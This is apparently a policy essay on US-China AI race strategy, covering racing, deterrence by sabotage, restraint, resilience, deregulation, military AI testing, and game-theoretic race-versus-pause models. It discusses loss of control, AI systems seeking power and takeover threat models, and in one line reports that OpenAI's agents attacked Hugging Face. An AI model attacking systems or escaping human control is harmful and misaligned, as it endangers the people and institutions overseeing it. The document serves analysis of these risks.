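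This is a good reason to let officials act before anyone reviews their decision, but not to exempt the decision from review afterwards. American aviation law allows for both immediate action and later review. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends an airline's certificate in an emergency, the suspension can take effect immediately. The airline then has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to lift the suspension while the appeal continues, and the board must answer within five days.

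Several critics of the June controls want something similar for AI. The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if the process is fair, transparent and set out in law.

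Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier models, but he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Some evidence about AI may be too sensitive to publish, but an outside check would still be possible, because American judges already examine classified evidence in closed hearings. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a reviewer with the transportation board's deadline could have ruled on them almost two weeks before they ended.

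## How the same threat supports both racing and restraint

An official could have cited national security to defend both Trump's decision to call off the testing order in May 2026 and the export controls of the following month. A country that feels threatened by advanced AI might build it faster, hold back, threaten its rivals' projects or strengthen its own defences. Justifying any of these responses requires further assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about those assumptions.

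### Racing to stay ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. In outline, it runs:

1. The first state to build superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over all others.
2. An authoritarian state could use that advantage to make its rule permanent.
3. China may get there first if the United States does not stay ahead.
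4. A state with a comfortable lead can afford to slow down and make its AI safe.
5. Therefore the United States should compete fiercely for a large lead.

The fourth line of argument is that moving fast can support safety. Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead, for example by doing more work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Washington could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

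In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission also recommended racing to acquire artificial general intelligence through a "Manhattan Project-like program". It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI companies and give AI supplies top priority in defence procurement.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that several things must go right for Aschenbrenner's plan to work. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without China starting a war to prevent it. It would then have to either intimidate China into accepting its terms or disarm it with tolerable losses. The US government would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned. An American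 monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States.

That last assumption looks like the weakest. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that if AI took over AI research and made it ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into one year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace, and a three-month pause for safety would give up half of it. A government that raced because it thought a small lead could be decisive would find such a pause very hard to accept, whoever led it. It might still pause, since it would remain three months ahead. But in May 2026 Trump treated the American lead as a reason to put off testing.

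Hendrycks and colleagues object to the Manhattan Project idea because China would notice. They imagine a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites and open to attack, where many of the best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. China might sabotage the project or overtake it. If neither happened, the Americans might lose control of their AI, or keep control but fail to gain a decisive weapon, and Beijing would still regard the attempt as a severe provocation. The compound and the goal of world domination go beyond what the Commission recommended, so the objection has less force against a programme of ordinary contracts, though China might not see much difference.

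### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rival powers deter each other from seeking dominance, cooperate to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and go on competing in other ways.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival with a vastly more powerful AI threatens other states' survival whether or not it keeps control of the system. Other states can sabotage such a project fairly easily, so they will, and a state that expects sabotage has little reason to start. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the situation of the AI powers.

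The sabotage could take several forms, in rising order of severity:

- spying on developers' phones and messages
- secretly tampering with training so that the finished model performs badly
- openly attacking a data centre's cooling or power supply with computer viruses
- bombing the data centre
- widening the conflict to targets that have nothing to do with AI

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying a data centre would not protect it well. Construction would take three to five times as long, the cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike before it was finished. They want governments to explain in advance what they would do at each level of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks one that only runs consumer services.

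The biggest weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that the punishment is milder. A nuclear attacker risks the destruction of its own society, whereas a state that loses a data centre can build another. If its leaders think advanced AI could give them permanent dominance, they may decide to risk losing the data centre, and try again if they lose it.

The threat may also lack credibility. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. The critics they cite include Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose 2025 response is titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues accept that a state might run such a risk if it had clear evidence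 that a rival's AI was improving itself at runaway speed.

Such evidence would be hard to get. Spies can count missiles, but they can't easily tell how capable an unfinished model will be. A government that acts too early starts a conflict over an ordinary commercial product, but if it waits too long, it may be too late to deter anything. Inspections would help, but rivals would have to negotiate them, and Hendrycks and colleagues present avoiding lengthy treaty negotiations as an advantage of MAIM. Deterrence might well stop an open bid for world domination, but it is much less clear how governments should apply it to the ambiguous projects that are more likely to come first.

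Threats of sabotage don't work on terrorists, so the nonproliferation part of the strategy limits what they can obtain. It starts with chips, because the computing power that goes into a model closely predicts its test results. Sellers would need a licence that named each buyer. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against records, and smuggled chips could detect that they had crossed a border and shut down. Developers would guard their models' weights well enough to stop a well-funded terrorist group. Hendrycks and colleagues think that keeping out the best foreign spies as well would take years and drive away the Chinese researchers American companies rely on. It would also undermine MAIM, which depends on each side knowing what the other is building.

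Chip controls weaken as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution. They want it to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

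The last part, competitiveness, means that a state should still make itself strong. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making chips at home, building drones that don't depend on Chinese parts, easing immigration for AI scientists, and using AI in military command as long as people approve the most dangerous attacks. This is hard to reconcile with deterrence, because a rival that sees a country gathering chips, drones and automated command systems may conclude that it is seeking dominance. The clearest boundary Hendrycks and colleagues offer is fully autonomous AI research, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already do a crucial share of the engineering. A government would have to decide how much human involvement is enough to stay within that boundary, and persuade its rival to agree.

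### Restraint

Rendall and colleagues take the threat from superintelligence as seriously as Aschenbrenner does, and reach almost the opposite conclusion:

1. At most one state can win a race, and it may not be the United States.
2. A race makes war between nuclear powers more likely.
3. A race makes it more likely that people lose control of AI altogether.
4. China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence.
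5. Therefore the United States should work on AI safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race.

The danger of war comes partly from speed, because leaders have less time to decide in a crisis as armies automate. A weaker nuclear power might also let AI make launch decisions so that it could still retaliate after a surprise attack, and the Soviet Union built a partly similar system. Uncertainty adds to the danger, because two states that disagree about how much AI has strengthened each of them may both expect to win. Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a war to begin.

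Rendall and colleagues argue that a race raises the risk of loss of control because it leaves less time for alignment research, draws money and staff away from it, and encourages secrecy between people who need to share results. It also increases the number of developers who might make a fatal mistake. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 40%. This is an example of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious member of a group determines the outcome for everyone.

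Fearon, who doubts that AI will overturn the nuclear balance, asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people would have had trouble imagining viruses, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. The reply is a fair reason not to dismiss the risk, but it doesn't help a government estimate how large the risk is.

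The fourth premise, about China, is the easiest to dispute. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence was constructed almost entirely by "US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that the United States has not raced consistently either, since it has allowed some exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China.

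On the other side, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and in 2025 called AI a strategic technology. Yet China has required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023, and one assessment delayed a product from the Chinese company Baidu by about six months. These facts suggest that the government wants to lead in AI but will accept some delay for the sake of political control. They don't show that it is trying to build superintelligence first, though a secret programme could look the same from outside. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China does and says in public.

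Even if China were racing, the dangers of war and loss of control would remain, though the United States would give up more by holding back alone. Rendall and colleagues want governments to share solutions to alignment, as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This may be the most useful part of their proposal, because it doesn't require anyone to hold back and no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI.

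The comparison is imperfect because a lock on a warhead doesn't make the warhead more powerful, but better alignment would make a hostile army's AI more useful to it. A country should accept that trade if it fears loss of control more than conquest, but it might refuse if it fears conquest more.

### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question how quickly this would happen. They agree that AI is transformative and improving fast, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They expect AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended work. They conclude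 that governments should reform their institutions, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

This position is attractive partly because a government can act on it without knowing who is ahead. Vaccines, backup systems and quick software repairs protect a country from a terrorist, a foreign army or a runaway AI agent. Many of these measures would be worth paying for even if AI proved less dangerous than people fear.

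The claim that slow-moving organisations make the threat manageable is weaker, because attackers and defenders don't change at the same speed. A criminal can start using a new model on the day of its release, while a hospital may take months to install a patch. The maintainers of open-source software have already struggled to fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. Slow adoption gives a government time to prepare for lost jobs, but it can make a cyberattack worse. Kapoor and colleagues could reasonably answer that this is why resilience deserves more money.

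Resilience would also do little against a state that could disarm its rivals, or against an AI that nobody could stop. Someone who thinks those outcomes are likely would want another strategy as well as resilience, which is compatible with all the others.

### Security as a reason to block rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the security framing is part of the problem. Abiri describes a bargain called the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules now to win the race and writes them afterwards. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. Supporters said the country needed the ban to beat China.

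Loosening rules to stay ahead in AI makes a country safer only if its lead lasts, the rules would have slowed its developers substantially, and developing advanced AI first adds more security than careless development takes away. Abiri argues that none of these conditions holds.

The evidence on how long a lead lasts is fairly good but somewhat old. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Part of that fall is probably due to the test being easy, since two models that both score nearly full marks may still differ a lot in ability. In late 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models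 were still some months behind the American leaders. That is a short lead for most weapons, but it could matter a great deal if AI began to speed up its own development.

Abiri has a harder time showing that rules cause little delay. American regulators' median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after several reforms. A British scheme that let financial companies test products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40%. Both examples compare a slow form of regulation with a faster one, so they don't show that regulation is faster than no regulation. Baidu's six-month wait is evidence that rules can delay an AI company. Abiri also acknowledges that bad rules can be expensive, and cites an American banking law that raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

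The most persuasive objection to safety rules is that they weaken national security. But rules that make laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA would reduce the danger of an engineered pandemic and would barely slow AI developers. A politician who opposes them in the name of national security has confused the country's safety with the industry's convenience. Other rules do slow developers in exchange for safety, and whether they are justified depends on how much security the lost speed would have provided.

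Events since 2025 count against the stronger claim that a security framing favours deregulation. Security concerns led to both the testing order and the export controls of June 2026. The framing gives whoever uses it more political power, and safety advocates now use it too.

### Lower standards for military AI

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that fear of losing to China has led the American military to adopt general-purpose AI models without the tests that engineers apply to other critical equipment.

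Many of those tests grew out of the Cold War arms race. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop methods for measuring the risk of nuclear technology and comparing it with a fixed limit. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risk and the public's institutions should decide how much of it to accept.

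Engineers still work with explicit limits. On a common scale with four levels, a safety mechanism at the strictest level may fail no more than once in 10,000 times someone needs it. A mechanism that fails once in 50 times reaches only the lowest level. Engineers then write a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

AI companies have borrowed the term but often leave out the numbers and the particular use, according to Khlaaf and Myers West. A company may promise that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what counts as one or how small the chance must be. General tests of ability don't make up for these omissions. A good score on puzzles is little evidence that a model can safely help choose targets. Aviation authorities, by comparison, approve a specific aircraft design for specific conditions.

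Israeli forces in Gaza reportedly used commercial AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted Arabic conversations, although such models are known to make more mistakes in Arabic than in English. Another Israeli system estimated how many civilians were in an area from the mobile phones connected to nearby towers, without accounting for phones that were switched off or children who had none. In the United States, the Navy's chief information officer warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations.

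A defender of rapid adoption could argue that an army with slower, better-tested tools might lose to one with faster, worse ones. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that unreliable AI is itself a military weakness, because it leads to bad decisions and gives an enemy new ways to attack. This seems right for systems that choose targets or control weapons. The argument is weaker for routine paperwork, where a mistake does little harm and someone can correct it.

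Their criticism of AI safety researchers is less convincing. They regard worries about autonomous AI as speculative and say they distract attention from ordinary engineering. But since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, there has been evidence for at least part of the worry. A laboratory needs to test whether its model could help a stranger make a weapon. A general needs to know how often a targeting system fails, which requires a separate test even if the model passes the first.

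Hendrycks and colleagues give some support to both sides. They warn that human approval could become a reflex, with an officer repeatedly clicking "accept". But they also suggest that human approval may matter less for every minor engagement than for the severe ones. Without a measured failure rate, a commander has little basis for deciding which engagements AI can handle alone.

### The beliefs that divide the positions

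Much of the case for racing depends on how decisive a lead would be. If the leader could disarm everyone else, coming second might mean losing the country's independence, and both racing and sabotage would look reasonable. If rivals catch up within months and nuclear deterrence survives, the winner gains much less. A government would then have little reason to give up safety for speed, and even less to bomb a rival's data centre. Nobody has yet seen a fully automated AI research programme, so past gaps between American and Chinese models can't show whether a future gap would close or widen.

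Beliefs about loss of control matter just as much. Hendrycks and colleagues think people would probably lose control of AI if they let it conduct its own research at full speed, and that this would probably harm the winner of a race too. They contrast the risks that officials might accept in a race with the limit set by the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought the first atomic test should go ahead only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in a million. A 1% chance of losing control would be more than 3,000 times as high. Someone who thinks engineers will solve the control problem in time can worry more about a hostile government that keeps control of its AI.

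In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI systems would seek power by 2043. The concern is therefore widespread among experts, but this result doesn't establish that such systems would succeed. A government needs to estimate how likely they are to succeed before it can compare this danger with the danger from a rival.

The positions also differ on whether a rival is already racing. If China is racing, American restraint could give it the lead unless it agrees to hold back too. If it isn't, an American crash programme could give it a reason to start. Intelligence agencies can look for secret laboratories and unexplained chip purchases, but their findings may soon be out of date, because China's plans depend partly on what it believes the United States is doing.

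## When self-interest favours an agreement

Two hostile governments can both hold back from building dangerous AI without trusting or liking each other, if each expects to do better that way. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this is likely. Researchers have applied it to AI races since at least 2013. Their models are too simple to predict what the United States or China will do, but they help show which beliefs would make an agreement hold and how much of the problem money could solve.

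### Two dilemmas

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the prisoner's dilemma to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians who devised it at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they betray each other.

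For AI, the choice is between racing and pausing. In each cell below, the first number is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to pause, racing gives A a payoff of 3 and pausing gives it 2. If A expects B to race, racing gives A 1 and pausing gives it 0. So A races either way. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each if both had paused. Promising to pause doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking the promise.

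In a trust dilemma, mutual restraint is worth more than winning alone:

| Trust dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best to pause if B pauses and to race if B races. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state can gain by changing course alone. With these numbers, A should pause if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do the same.

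The two situations differ in whether a state would race against a rival it knew would pause. If it would, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma and need some way to punish cheating. Otherwise, they mainly need to reassure each other.

Abraham and colleagues work out when countries face a prisoner's dilemma and when they face a trust dilemma. Suppose that being first to develop artificial general intelligence is worth 10 to a country and coming second is worth 4, because the second country still gets some use from the technology. If both move at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that speeds up alone might raise its chance to 80%, which is worth an extra 0.3 × (10 − 4) = 1.8. Speeding up also exposes both countries to the risk of a catastrophe. They face a prisoner's dilemma if they estimate the expected harm from that risk at less than 1.8, and a trust dilemma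 if they estimate it at more.

### Racing to the Precipice

Most of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses how careful to be on a scale from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus caution wins. If the winner chose a caution of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and otherwise causes a disaster.

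A team that succeeds gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the losing team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are bitter rivals (enmity e = 1), capability ranges from 0 to 1, and nobody knows how capable anyone is. By Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, each team chooses a caution of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose full caution and there is no chance of disaster.

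Information can also make the race more dangerous. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% whether the two bitter rivals learn only their own capabilities or each other's too. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has little room for caution. If it is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival, it chooses a caution level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

Nobody in the model can choose not to build the AI, though that choice matters for an agreement. Some later models include it, and some also let the harm from a disaster exceed the value of winning.

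### The argument that a race defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this, act rationally and care most about their own survival. These assumptions make racing attractive, but the paper argues that a state that races under them has to overcome three dangers.

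To win a race to advanced AI, a state first has to avoid a war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack before the project is finished. The rival might not attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing either. Secrecy might prevent an attack, but a state can't easily hide huge data centres. Or the rival might hold off because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety.

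The state would then have to keep control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved very quickly, since rivals would otherwise catch up. Engineers would find it hardest to develop methods of control at that speed. An AI that could defeat any army would also threaten the country that built it.

Even a controlled superintelligence could end democracy in the country that built it. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. An American victory in the race might therefore destroy the political system it was supposed to protect.

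Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and restraint against a racing rival 0. (The paper prints the 2 and the 0 swapped.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think verification could be enough even if it is far from perfect.

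The weak point is the 10, which they assume. They write that both countries would prefer not to build superintelligence if there is a "non-negligible probability" of war, loss of control or political upheaval at home. But such a probability may not be enough, because a state might accept a real danger for a large enough prize. It also isn't enough that both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, since that is true in a prisoner's dilemma too.

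In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, it will build superintelligence despite knowing the danger. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse that decision.

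The choice therefore depends on how large the danger is compared with the benefit of winning. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post, gives a rule for when the race becomes a trust dilemma. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the chance of catastrophe has to reach 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, 1% is enough, but if the two are equal, the chance has to reach 50%. Two governments that agree on the chance of catastrophe can therefore choose opposite policies if they disagree about how bad it would be compared with the benefit of winning.

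### A worked example

None of these calculations includes the economic cost of holding back. A small invented example can show how much difference it makes. Two equally capable states each decide whether to race or pause:

- Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If both pause, each gets ½.
- A state that races beats one that pauses. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.
- Each racer independently has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Nobody wins in that case, and both states lose C.
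- A state that pauses pays an economic cost of k, whatever the other does.

C and k are on the same scale as the prize. If C is 2, the gap between defeat and catastrophe is twice the gap between victory and defeat.

A state that races alone wins safely 85% of the time and causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, so it can expect 0.85 − 0.15C. If both race, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. Each state wins in half of those cases, which is worth 0.36125, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.2775. One state's expected payoffs are therefore:

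| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 − k | −0.15C − k |
| State races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.36125 − 0.2775C |

Suppose first that safety is free, so k = 0. Against a rival that pauses, a state should also pause if 0.5 > 0.85 − 0.15C, which is true when C > 0.35 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.33. Against a rival that races, it should pause if −0.15C > 0.36125 − 0.2775C, which is true when C > 0.36125 ÷ 0.1275, or about 2.83.

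If pausing reduces the payoff by 0.1, a tenth of the value of winning, the thresholds become 3.0 (0.45 ÷ 0.15) and about 3.62 (0.46125 ÷ 0.1275).

| | k = 0 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing is best whatever the rival does | C below 2.33 | C below 3.0 |
| Both outcomes are stable | C from 2.33 to 2.83 | C from 3.0 to 3.62 |
| Pausing is best whatever the rival does | C above 2.83 | C above 3.62 |

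Removing the economic cost of safety makes restraint easier. If C is 2.6, states that would certainly have raced could avoid the race by agreement. If C is 3.2, states that would have needed an agreement to pause would each pause without one.

But if C is 2, both states race even though pausing costs them nothing, because each wants to beat its rival and fears being beaten. When C is between 2.33 and 2.83, only fear keeps the race going, since neither state would race if it knew its rival was pausing. This example illustrates the independence reading, because the danger from the rival remains even when k is zero and neither state has an economic reason to race.

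How sure a state must be that its rival will pause also depends on C. With free safety and C at 2.4, a state should pause only if it is at least 85% sure; at 2.7, 24% is enough. Katzke and Futerman's optimism about imperfect verification is therefore justified if governments consider the catastrophe bad enough, but not if they are close to the point where racing is in their interest anyway.

Other models support the same conclusion. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a game in which a pause saves money because the states stop paying for development. Each state gets 2.5 from mutual restraint and 1.0 from a mutual race. Lower costs account for 0.6 of the difference and lower risk for 0.9. Each state would still race if it could do so without the other responding, because a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. In one of the games in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial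 General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, yet they end up sabotaging each other.

The three zones in the table also appear in a more realistic model, where the players can change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that risk a disaster whenever their AI gets ahead of safety research. They find that if the danger is low, only racing is stable among the equilibria they compare. If it is high, restraint is stable and an all-out race isn't. In between, both are stable. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Faster progress in safety research favours restraint, but it doesn't always rule out a race, even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can develop AI.

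### What payments can and cannot do

Since the economic cost is part of the problem, one state could pay another to pause. This can work when pausing would cost one state much more than the other. Suppose that in the worked example C is 3.2, and that pausing costs one state 0.2 and the other nothing. The first state will race, because its threshold is 0.55 ÷ 0.15, or about 3.67. If the second state pays it 0.1 for as long as both pause, each bears a cost of 0.1, and a mutual pause becomes stable. The payer also gains, getting 0.4 from the agreement compared with −0.48 if it pauses while the other races.

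Payments between two states with equal costs don't help, because each would have to pay back whatever it received. If C is 2, each state would need 0.05 more than full compensation for its economic losses before it preferred to pause alongside its rival. They can't both profit by paying each other, so the money would have to come from a third party. The two states could instead agree to punish whichever of them raced, but they would then have to detect racing.

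The winner of an AI race could in theory promise to share its gains. That would reduce the fear of losing, which compensation for lost growth would not do. But a state with decisive military superiority could break the promise, and nobody could force it to pay. A state that fears domination also has reason to worry that its rival could spend any compensation for lost growth on chips.

Countries may also need a larger economic benefit from restraint as powerful AI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues consider countries that earn something from ordinary AI every year until one of them develops artificial general intelligence. Suppose the strategic gain from speeding up exceeds the expected harm from the added risk by 0.8. If the breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening each year, restraint is in a country's interest only if the country earns about 0.09 a year more at the normal pace than by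 speeding up. If the chance is 50%, it must earn 0.8 a year more, about nine times the extra amount needed at 10%. If yearly earnings are the same either way, only the strategic gain and the risk matter, as in the version of the game that countries play only once.

Economic incentives are more promising for countries that aren't close to building the most dangerous systems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to share AI resources and technology with such countries if they join a treaty. Under another proposal, an international organisation would certify states that follow its standards, and members would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. These incentives are more likely to persuade a country that mainly wants access to AI than one that expects to dominate the field or fears that its neighbour will.

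### A leader and a laggard

In the worked example the two states are equally capable, which is rarely true of real rivals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race to superintelligence between a frontrunner and a laggard. The results depend on four variables:

- The capability gap (Δ) is how far ahead the frontrunner is.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps its AI under control is worth 1 − W.
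- The cost of uncontrolled AI (C) falls on both states and can be greater than 1.
- Uncertainty (σ) reflects how little anyone knows about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build it.

A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1 but moves more slowly. If both choose the same policy, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the gap between them and σ is the uncertainty. With no gap, the probability is 50%. As the gap grows or the uncertainty shrinks, the probability approaches 100%.

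The paper's appendix derives the cost of catastrophe above which each state should pause. If its rival pauses, the threshold is

C = W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

and if its rival races, the threshold is

C = sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

Here B is (1 − s)/σ, the speed gained by racing, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both choose the same policy. A state that would probably lose in that case therefore has more reason to race.

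Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", they may both race or both pause, as in the trust dilemma. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to catch up. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. The table applies their formulas with the largest winner's advantage (W = 1) and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), first for evenly matched states and then for a frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning on equal terms (Δ = 0.2).

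| Situation | Equal states | Clear frontrunner |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | C below 1.59 | C below 1.35 |
| Trust | C from 1.59 to 8.86 | does not occur |
| Subversion | does not occur | C from 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Safe Harmony | C above 8.86 | C above 3.56 |

A clear lead can therefore make a pause more or less likely. When C is 5, equal states need to reassure each other, but a clear frontrunner would pause without reassurance and the laggard would follow. When C is 2, equal states could agree to pause, but a laggard would race against a pausing frontrunner because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A leading country that slows down to set an example may only make racing more attractive to the country behind it.

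Both states find it easier to hold back when winning matters less. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. Greater uncertainty also makes it easier to hold back, because racing is then less likely to secure victory. If σ doubles to 0.2 while W stays at 1, the thresholds fall to 0.76 and 2.16.

Equal states race when C is low, even though the model includes no economic cost of pausing. Adding a cost of 0.1, as in the worked example, would raise the threshold for pausing when the rival pauses from 1.59 to about 2.40. Lowering the cost of safety makes an agreement more likely here too, but doesn't guarantee one.

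Roussel and colleagues call their cautious option a moratorium, but it is closer to slow and perfectly careful development. Even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence, and it does so with no risk. The results apply less to a permanent ban, where nobody would win, or to a temporary halt that left some danger when development resumed.

Roussel and colleagues also count only the winner's safety level, so a second racer adds no danger of its own. This largely explains why equal states need such a high C before they pause against a racing rival. In the worked example, a state that pauses alone cuts the chance of catastrophe from about 28% to 15%. In their model, pausing alone cuts it only from 15% to about 12%, because the careless rival usually wins. If every racer might cause a disaster even after losing, as seems likely when several laboratories have dangerous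 systems, pausing alone reduces the risk more than their model implies.

### How far to trust the models

The 15% in both examples is Roussel and colleagues' own judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers. Of more than 2,700 researchers in the data they cite, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. In an older survey, the combined chance given to bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%. These surveys offer only limited support for the 15%, because researchers were judging how AI might turn out overall, whereas the model requires an estimate of how much danger a state adds by racing instead of pausing.

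The answer depends heavily on the risk per racer. In the worked example with free safety, a 5% risk per racer raises the thresholds from 2.33 and 2.83 to 9 and 9.5, while a 30% risk lowers them to about 0.67 and 1.17. Nobody can measure C either, so anyone who confidently says that AI is or isn't a prisoner's dilemma is relying mostly on their own estimates.

Governments act on their own estimates of the risk, and these may differ. Suppose C is 5, and one state believes the risk is 30% while the other believes it is 5%. The first will pause and the second will race, whatever the other does. Compensation for lost growth wouldn't change the second state's choice, but evidence that raised its estimate to 15% would. Sharing safety test results and accident investigations may therefore help secure an agreement more than sharing money would.

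Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried. They cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the new safety institutes. Their evidence of government action mostly ends in 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The accidents of 2026 have given governments new reasons for concern, but the trend is less steady than the paper suggests.

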